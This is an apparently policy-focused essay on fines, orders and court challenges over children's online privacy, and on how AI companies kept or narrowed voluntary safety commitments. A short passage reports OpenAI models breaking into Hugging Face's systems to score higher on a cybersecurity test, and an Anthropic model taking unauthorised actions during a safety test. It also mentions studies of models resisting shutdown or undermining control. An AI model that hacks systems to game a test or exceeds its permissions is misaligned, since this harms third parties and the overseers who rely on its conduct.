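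Large programmes also have to face a realistic prospect of losing approval. The FTC has a reason to hesitate, because revoking a large programme's approval would end legal protection for all its members at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Giving those members a few months to join another programme would make it easier for the FTC to act.

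## Penalties, delays and court challenges

A company that can't avoid a duty can still decide not to meet it. Economists explain that choice with a simple deterrence model, which Gary Becker developed for crime in the 1960s. A firm that counts only money complies when:

*C* < *p* × *F* ÷ (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> + *R*

*C* is the cost of complying, including staff time, age checks and any revenue lost because the product becomes less engaging. *F* is the size of the penalty, and *p* is the chance that a regulator ever imposes it. Firms care less about money they will pay later, so the formula discounts the penalty at the firm's annual rate, *r*, over the *t* years between the breach and the payment. At a rate of 10%, a penalty due in four years counts for about two thirds of its face value. *R* is the expected cost of damage to the firm's reputation, which could lead advertisers to leave or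 angry politicians to pass stricter laws.

In this model, even a large fine can have little effect if the firm thinks it unlikely. If a firm sees a one-in-twenty chance of a £20 million fine, the expected cost is £1 million, and less if the fine is delayed. A firm that pays a fine usually has to comply afterwards, so *C* covers only what it saves by complying late.

### Penalties since 2019

The table lists the best-known penalties and settlements over children's data, plus two much larger American settlements from August 2026. For the American cases, the conduct listed is what the government alleged.

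| Company | Conduct | Penalty or settlement | Amount | Required product changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (US) | Until 2019 | September 2019 | $170m | A system for channel owners to label children's videos |
| Epic Games, maker of Fortnite (US) | From 2017 | December 2022 | $275m under COPPA, plus $245m in refunds over purchases | Voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers |
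| TikTok (UK) | May 2018 to mid-2020 | April 2023 | £12.7m | None |
| Amazon, over Alexa (US) | From 2018 | May 2023 | $25m | Delete inactive child profiles and certain recordings |
| Microsoft, over Xbox (US) | 2015 to 2020 | June 2023 | $20m | Delete a child's sign-up data within two weeks if no parent consents |
| Disney (US) | From 2020 | September 2025 | $10m | Review whether its YouTube videos are made for children |
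| MediaLab, owner of Imgur (UK) | Until September 2025 | February 2026 | £247,590 | None |
| Reddit (UK) | Until July 2025 | February 2026 | £14.47m | None |
| TikTok (US) | From 2019 | August 2026 | $300m, plus $100m if a 2019 order ends | None |
| Meta (US states) | Before the states sued in 2023 | August 2026, proposed | $17bn | Notifications muted in school hours, new time limits |

TikTok's British fine was £12.7 million, the figure given in Harris-Davison (2026), in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*, and in The News International's report that TikTok had agreed to pay. Slaughter and May (2026) put it at £14.5 million, which is probably the euro amount reported in pounds, since £12.7 million was worth about €14.5 million at the time.

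The ICO had first proposed fining TikTok £27 million. Sky News' *Reddit fined more than £14m over children's privacy failures* (2026) says TikTok negotiated it down, while the ICO said in 2023 that it had dropped one of its provisional findings after hearing from the company. Either way, a firm estimating *F* in advance could easily have been wrong by a factor of two.

Most of these amounts are small for the companies involved. YouTube's $170 million was about 0.1% of its parent company's revenue that year, or roughly nine hours' worth. The exception is the proposed Meta settlement, which equals around a month of the company's revenue.

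TikTok was fined in Britain almost three years after its breach ended in mid-2020. It stopped contesting the fine only in September 2026, by which time a child who was 12 when the breach ended was an adult.

### Working the model for Reddit

The ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026) gives two reasons for the fine. Reddit had no measures to check ages until July 2025, so it had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13, whom its terms excluded. It also hadn't assessed the risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed teenagers on the platform.

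The ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million, which was about a fifth of the maximum and about three days of the company's revenue. The maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Reddit reported revenue of about $2.2 billion for 2025, so its maximum was around £68 million. *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* (Wraight, 2026) compares the fine with the £17.5 million figure, which makes it look close to the maximum.

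| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty (*F*) | £14.47m | Published |
| Legal maximum | £68m | 4% of published revenue, at $1.30 to the pound |
| Delay (*t*) | 4.5 years | From September 2021, when companies had to follow the Code, to the fine |
| Discount rate (*r*) | 10% | Guess |
| Cost of complying (*C*) | £2m | Guess: 10 million age checks at 20p each, with no allowance for users who leave |
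| Chance of a penalty (*p*) | Unknown | Solved for below |
| Reputation (*R*) | Zero | Guess, to see what the fine does alone |

Discounted over four and a half years, the £14.47 million fine comes to £9.4 million in September 2021 money. The £2 million cost of complying is 21% of that. If Reddit had cared only about money, it would have complied in 2021 as long as it thought the chance of this fine was above roughly one in five. If it had expected the legal maximum, a chance of about 5% would have been enough. If complying had cost £10 million, it would not have been worthwhile even if the £14.47 million fine had been certain.

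Reddit may not have put the chance of a fine that high in 2021, when the ICO had not yet fined anyone for failing to protect children's data under the Code. By February 2026 the ICO had fined two platforms in its current push, and its Children's Code Strategy covered 34. That crude ratio suggests a chance of around 6%, although the ICO may fine others later. At 6%, the expected penalty is only about £550,000, so the rest of the incentive to comply has to come from concern for reputation.

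The result depends heavily on the guesses. With a cheaper age check or a more nervous board, complying would be the better choice under the same formula. Reddit also couldn't have known in 2021 how much its revenue would grow. The example is more useful for comparing the inputs than for explaining Reddit's decision. Doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size, while issuing the same fine two years sooner would have raised the fine's value by only about a fifth.

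Reddit changed its product before the ICO fined it, so the fine itself doesn't explain the change. In July 2025 Reddit began verifying ages for access to mature content and asking new users to state their age. The ICO's provisional findings, which Wraight dates to 8 July, may have contributed. But Ofcom's children's codes, which require strict age checks for pornography, took effect the same month. Reddit seems to have been responding more to Ofcom than to the ICO, because it verified ages where Ofcom's rules required it and elsewhere relied on self-declaration, which the ICO had told it was easy to bypass.

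The big platforms' behavior in 2021 is harder to explain with the model. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok changed their defaults that summer, when the ICO had never issued a fine under the Code and *p* must have looked small. Either the changes cost the companies little or *R* was large. Meta expected to lose some engagement from private accounts, so reputation and the threat of stricter laws probably influenced the companies a good deal. Those pressures would have to be even stronger under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which caps a penalty at $1 million per violation.

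### TikTok in the United States

Deterrence should be strongest for a company that a regulator has already caught. TikTok is the main test of this, and the results aren't encouraging.

In February 2019 the US government sued Musical.ly, a video app that had merged into TikTok the year before. The government alleged that many users were under 13 and that thousands of parents had complained about accounts their children had opened. The company settled for $5.7 million and a court order. *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the terms. The order permanently banned the company from violating COPPA and required it to delete data from existing underage accounts and keep compliance records for ten years. The government could also demand further reports under penalty of perjury or question employees directly.

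In August 2024 the Justice Department sued again, alleging that TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, had "spent years knowingly allowing millions of children under 13" on the platform, as Biometric Update reported. *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the department also accused the companies of keeping accounts they knew belonged to young children and ignoring parents' requests to delete them. TikTok said it was proud of its efforts to protect children. The companies settled in August 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

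For a company in TikTok's position, the legal maximum would be a poor guide to the likely penalty. The FTC put the maximum at $51,744 per violation per day, so a single violation for each of a million children would have come to about $52 billion. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million, which is 70 times the 2019 penalty but about 1.2% of the $33 billion in annual revenue that the campaign group Fairplay cites in its *Statement on the DOJ’s $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026).

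Under the settlement, TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 order, parts of which run until 2029. Fairplay objected that the settlement would impose no new obligations on TikTok and would remove its existing ones. DW reported that the Justice Department specified no action beyond the payment. The department argued that TikTok had changed its ownership, management, compliance functions and privacy practices since the lawsuit.

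The new American joint venture that runs TikTok told the court that it asks all users for their date of birth and has sophisticated systems for finding children who lie about their age. In a tentative ruling on 18 September 2026, Judge George Wu wrote that without further details he could not tell whether TikTok's changes amounted to "a durable remedy", according to *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (Shepardson, 2026). At the hearing three days later, he said he would not end the order just because the government had asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

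The judge's tentative ruling rejected a request that concerned only the 2019 order, and $300 million of the $400 million settlement did not depend on that request. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes the ruling as a rejection of the whole settlement. The ruling also left the government free to try again with better evidence. After the hearing, the 2019 order was still in force and the last $100 million was not yet due.

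Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, gives two readings of the $100 million. The government may have negotiated it as an extra payment that it could collect if it got TikTok released from the order. Or TikTok may have thought it was worth $100 million, about 17 times the original penalty, to escape court supervision with less than three years of duties left. The second reading would mean that a company can object to an order far more than to a fine. But if the allegations are true, the same order failed to stop TikTok from collecting young children's data for five years. Powers to demand reports and question employees help only if officials use them.

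### How the YouTube settlement changed children's videos

The YouTube settlement required a more specific change, and researchers have measured some of its effects. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertising on videos labelled as made for children and turned off comments and several other features on them, worldwide and for all viewers, including parents.

*COPPAcalypse?*, by Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues, uses data on 5,066 top American YouTube channels to compare children's channels with others before and after the change. The children's channels produced 13% less content and shifted towards videos for a general audience. Their views fell by 22%. Production and viewing also became more concentrated among the largest children's channels, which suggests that small creators suffered most.

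Two mechanisms probably contributed. Creators earned less per view without personalised advertising, so they had less reason to make children's videos. YouTube was also allowed to use less data to match videos to viewers, which makes it harder for a child to come across a small channel. The pandemic complicates the comparison because lockdowns began about ten weeks after the change and may have affected children's viewing differently from adults'. Comparing the two groups of channels removes only the effects they shared.

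It is unclear how bad the loss was. A count of videos doesn't distinguish science lessons from toy advertisements, and some parents would welcome fewer advertisements. YouTube also promised $100 million over three years for original children's content, which may have replaced some of what disappeared. Still, the settlement protected children's data partly at the expense of the people who made content for them, and neither the FTC nor New York's attorney general had intended to reduce children's programming or favour big channels.

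The FTC alleged that Disney set labels for whole channels rather than individual videos, so some children's videos were labelled "not made for kids" and carried personalised advertising. In 2020 YouTube changed the labels on more than 300 Disney videos and told the company, but according to the FTC, Disney kept its policy. YouTube was therefore catching some false labels, although the settlement hadn't required it to, but a large media company could apparently keep such a policy for years before facing a $10 million penalty.

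### Did orders do more than fines?

Enforcement probably changed what children experienced when the order named a specific change that an outsider could check. A $170 million payment alone would have made no visible difference to a child watching YouTube, but the accompanying changes altered the advertising on every video labelled as made for children. Their effects were large enough to show up in statistics on thousands of channels.

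Epic's settlement supports the same view, but less clearly. The order required Epic to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers, after the FTC alleged that Fortnite matched them with strangers who bullied and harassed them. But Epic had already introduced similar defaults in September 2022, three months before the settlement. The investigation may well have prompted that change. If so, the order was useful mostly because it stopped Epic from reversing it.

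In Britain, the ICO issued its three fines without an accompanying order, and none clearly led to a better product. Reddit had already changed, Imgur had left the country, and TikTok's breach was nearly three years old when it was fined. Such fines may mainly affect other companies, as the ICO intended. After the Imgur fine, Information Commissioner John Edwards warned that others could expect similar enforcement.

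The comparison is limited because American regulators usually obtain money and an order together. Nobody can observe what YouTube would have done under the order alone, or how seriously it would have negotiated without the threat of a financial penalty. TikTok's history also counts against any general claim about orders. Its 2019 order mainly required it to obey existing law, delete data and keep records, and left it to decide how to keep young children off the app. YouTube had to build a particular system, and anyone uploading a video could see whether it existed.

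The Meta cases should eventually provide better evidence. The Public's Radio reported that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta in March 2026 to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, but that the verdict did not force any immediate change to its products. In a second phase, a judge would decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and should pay to address the harm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

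The larger case, by a coalition of state attorneys general, included COPPA claims. In June Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Meta had not given parents the notices COPPA requires, according to Daily Journal's *Judge finds Meta violated child privacy law* (2026), but she left a jury to decide whether COPPA covered Meta. Meta settled during the trial in August. The deal still needed her approval as of OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). If it goes ahead, it will require a very large payment and specific defaults, but leave open whether COPPA covered Meta.

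### The British appeals

Both large British fines went to appeal. Reddit argued that the ICO's interpretation of the law would force it to collect more private information from its users (Figueiredo, 2026, *Reddit to appeal UK fine of £14.5m*). This is a serious objection to strict age checks, especially for a site where many people write under pseudonyms. It is a weaker answer to the finding that Reddit had not assessed the risks to children, because such an assessment requires no extra data from anyone.

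Reddit withdrew its appeal in December 2026, about three months before the hearing, so no tribunal will rule on either point. The ICO got its money but no judgment that would bind other companies. *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company said it still disagreed with the decision but was "putting this matter behind us".

TikTok's loss that August may have influenced Reddit. When the Upper Tribunal rejected TikTok's argument about artistic and journalistic material, it referred to the company's "operational and commercial choice not to require corroboration of users' warranted age" (quoted by Harris-Davison). That description would also fit Reddit before July 2025, and a lawyer who spoke to Harris-Davison expected the ruling to matter for other platforms with similar arguments.

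Delay alone is a poor reason to appeal. Reddit's challenge postponed its payment by a little over nine months, which was worth about £1 million at a 10% discount rate, before legal fees. Winning can be worth much more. If the tribunal had accepted TikTok's argument, a large part of the company's ordinary use of data might have fallen outside the main privacy rules, and the benefit would have lasted for years.

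Companies have also gone to court over regulators' demands for information. According to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*, the three companies challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content and lost because they could not show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. Such cases may matter beyond the data requests themselves, because a regulator that can't get internal data from a company is less likely to prove a breach, which reduces *p* for every rule it enforces.

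### NetChoice and the free-speech argument

In the United States, companies can challenge a law before anyone breaks it, and the First Amendment gives them a strong argument. NetChoice, the trade group that sued California over its design code in December 2022, has used that argument against children's online laws in many states.

Like the UK Code, the California act required companies to make settings private by default, limit their use of data, and either estimate users' ages or protect everyone as children. It required written risk assessments that covered whether a product might expose children to harmful content. Intentional violations could bring penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child.

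NetChoice objected most strongly to the assessment of content. The state can't forbid a website from showing a teenager lawful material about suicide, war or sex just because officials think it might upset her. The state shouldn't be able to reach the same result by making the website predict which material is harmful and plan how to reduce the risk. A company facing a heavy fine would probably remove anything doubtful, including material that helps a teenager in trouble. Age checks add to the problem because adults may have to identify themselves before reading lawful speech. Terms such as a child's "best interests" are so vague that a company can't know what it has to do.

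California replied that it was regulating products and data rather than speech. Requiring firms to turn off location tracking doesn't control what anyone publishes, and the same firms already operated under a similar code in Britain. This argument is convincing for location settings but much less so for an assessment of harmful content.

The courts have sometimes treated the act's assessments differently from its other provisions. In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the act before it took effect. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed that the assessments probably violated the First Amendment, because they required companies to give opinions about harmful content and act as censors for the state. But it sent the other provisions back to her for closer analysis, because it was not clear that a rule on default settings or manipulative design always restricts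 speech. In March 2025 she blocked the whole act again, reasoning that the test for which services it covered depended on their content, and California appealed again.

Two other rulings from 2025 were more favourable to the states. In June the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, which weakened the argument that any burden on adults is too much. In September the Ninth Circuit mostly refused to block a separate California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. Part of its reasoning was procedural, because NetChoice had challenged the law as a whole and whether a feed expresses a platform's own views may vary by platform. The court did block a rule on showing minors how many likes a post has received.

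These decisions leave room for a narrower American design code. Later state codes focus more on data and product features and less on content, but NetChoice sued over Maryland's code in February 2025, arguing that a duty to consider children's best interests still makes companies judge speech. The dispute could matter for AI laws, since many of them also require companies to write about risk. SB 53 has a better chance than California's design code of surviving such a challenge, because it concerns catastrophic harm rather than lawful material that might upset a reader.

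*Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026) describes NetChoice as backed by companies such as Meta and Google. Those two firms announced about two thirds of the changes in Wood's first count. They were therefore advertising new protections for children while paying a group to block an American law modelled on the Code that had encouraged those protections.

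A company can, without hypocrisy, think private accounts are a good idea and still believe that a state has no right to demand written opinions about harmful content. Members of a trade group don't all support every lawsuit it brings. Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so we can't tell whether the companies accepted the Code there because they agreed with it or because they had no comparable way to fight it.

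But many of the companies' changes were worldwide, so a teenager in California got Instagram's private default without any state law. In California, then, the companies were resisting a legal duty rather than that feature. Such a duty would have let the state inspect their reasoning, add requirements they had not chosen, and punish them if they later changed their minds.

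## How AI companies have kept voluntary commitments

Before the first frontier AI laws took effect, AI companies largely wrote their own safety promises and faced no specific penalty for breaking them, which was roughly the position the platforms wanted in California.

### Four ways a promise can fail

The clearest failure is xAI's broken promise about its safety framework. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the finished framework in August. xAI had set the deadline itself, and whether it met the date was not open to interpretation.

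Some voluntary commitments are too vague for anyone to show that a company broke them. In 2023 the companies that signed the White House commitments agreed "generally" to protect children. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The wording is so loose that another scorer could have failed Meta on the same facts.

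A company can also keep a promise in a way the public can't check. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the inside access it had promised outside evaluators a month earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions.

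Finally, a company can change a commitment before it has to meet it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger security once a model became dangerous enough, and this security originally had to protect against theft by the company's own employees. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the requirement to exclude insiders with standing access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the stronger standard. Anthropic recorded the change publicly and complied with the policy as amended.

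A count of broken promises would include only xAI's missed deadline. A company could keep a perfect record on that count just by wording its commitments vaguely and revising them before it breaks them.

### What the White House signatories had disclosed by 2024

In 2025, Wang and her colleagues published the first comprehensive check of the White House commitments. They scored all 16 signatories. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

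OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average is 54% in the published version's abstract, 53.3% in its results, and 52% in a preprint by Wang and colleagues. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

Even the lowest of these averages is somewhat inflated. Companies did best on watermarking, meaning methods of marking audio and images as AI-generated, with an average of 92%. But half of the signatories passed automatically because they had no models that produce audio or images. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average for the remaining 26 falls to just under 50%.

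Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Only the sixth of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish information about what they were doing.

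Secrecy doesn't explain every score of zero. Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so companies can disclose something about their security without revealing much. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme for insider risk. Some of the 11 companies mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to guard. Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models, although the commitment still covered weights it had not released. A company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with no security.

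The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. As with the Children's Code, a company can get credit for things it would have done anyway. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising.

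These scores describe 2024, and several of the companies now sell quite different products. Two newer assessments measure some of the same things, but neither repeats the White House test. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies on safety and gave none more than a C+. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university project that shares some researchers with the White House study, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The index had changed its questions and the companies it covered, which may explain part of the drop. Still, neither result suggests that disclosure improved much after 2024.

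### The Seoul deadline and late safety reports

The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because each company had promised to publish a safety framework by a deadline, the February 2025 summit in Paris. At least ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework or a draft by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before or around the time they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the few days before the summit or as it began. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline.

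xAI met it only with its draft, which applied to future models that the company was not yet developing. That kind of document satisfies a promise to publish something, but it places no limits on the models people are using.

Ten of 16 is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. Writing a framework was also the easiest commitment to keep, since it takes some staff time, whereas a company that holds back a finished model could lose its lead.

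The companies were less punctual with reports on individual models. These reports, often called system cards or model cards, describe a company's safety tests and their results.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release, and none planned |
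| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

OpenAI published its report on deep research when it opened the tool to more subscribers. Google said its March release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate report because it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on categories that the companies apply to their own models. An "experimental" model can be available to hundreds of thousands of people, and the label doesn't change the risk to them.

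In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a given model, so their wording doesn't settle the dispute. A late report doesn't mean the company skipped the tests, but outsiders can't challenge its judgement before release if they see the results three or six weeks afterwards.

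### How promises to pause became conditional

The strongest promises in the early frameworks were to stop developing or deploying models under certain conditions. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the company could not deploy a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, or further develop one whose risk remained "critical". Both companies have since revised these documents, and most changes to the promises have made them more conditional.

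When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it said that its safeguards would reduce society's risk only if other developers used similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what the others did. Revisions can extend a framework as well as weaken it, and that September the company added new risks to its own, including models that manipulate people and models that resist being shut down.

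In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, reserving the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. It also removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks, saying that its other policies would deal with it.

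Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that some of the security it had planned for later models was more than one company could achieve alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It offered regular public risk reports, a published list of safety goals and more outside review in place of the pause.

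The argument about competitors has some merit. If Anthropic had stopped for a year in 2026, its customers would probably have moved to OpenAI or Google, and the world would have had about as much dangerous AI as before. A company that knows it won't keep a promise is also more honest if it withdraws the promise in advance. But if companies promise to be careful only as long as the others are, they can all be released at once, because each company decides for itself whether a competitor has been reckless enough to free it.

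A promise to pause does not restrict a company while its models are too weak to trigger it, as was the case in 2023. Companies weakened their promises as models approached the levels at which they might have had to act. The companies would answer that this was also when they learned which parts of the promises were workable, and the dates fit both explanations. In either case, the 2023 text was a poor guide to what the companies would be committed to by 2026.

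### The pauses of 2026

Companies then paused some training, though no framework had clearly forced them to. In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

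These pauses came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided alone when to stop and restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The companies were also under a lot of outside pressure. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

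On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

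The company added a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. The concern is that each model will help build the next one faster than people can check the results.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that the announcement is a step in the right direction but thinks the delay achieves much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The main reason is that Anthropic's other research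 continues, and better training methods found during the six weeks can make up most of the lost time once pretraining begins.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, but it also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent support. The paper explains that the effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

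Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company can lose six weeks of its lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if capabilities arrived on the same day.

Critics want far more than the 14-day offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls it so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Lifland would rather see AI research and development paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and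 because he thinks companies can build it safely.

The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though one day's trading has many causes and the company had been public for less than two weeks. The pause on releases probably costs Anthropic more than the delay, because a model that is ready earns nothing from the public until it is released.

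Both of Anthropic's training pauses came after it had withdrawn its promise to pause, so in 2026 the company did more than its written commitment required. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. By early December it had announced the longer delay but not completed it, so the delay counts as an announced change, as do most of the other steps.

### Evaluators with inside access

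In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Altman responded by pledging the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei has long argued that a company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good practices to attract staff and customers. Altman's pledge is a fairly clear example, although OpenAI then delivered a weaker version of what he had pledged.

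*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people with this access at Anthropic, and that the company can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their reports |
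|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Roughly what an employee can see | Redact non-public information, but not veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, since November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The older terms allowed Anthropic to veto or cut *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, but it made no redactions. Two weeks later, under the new terms, it removed most of METR's best evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is probably because METR had seen far more, and a reviewer who has seen a company's research data can reveal more secrets than one who has read a single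 report.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. Withholding this information is reasonable, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but a company would also withhold it for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

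The access has already revealed information that Anthropic's public report left out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "about two" would have been more informative.

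METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By the end of November, Anthropic had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Outsiders almost never publicly challenged a company's self-assessment, as METR did here, under the earlier voluntary commitments.

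OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped", and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

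NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these terms with the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may well satisfy OpenAI's looser promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI goes no further than the pilot, this will be another case of a company narrowing a promise before anyone could hold it to the original wording.

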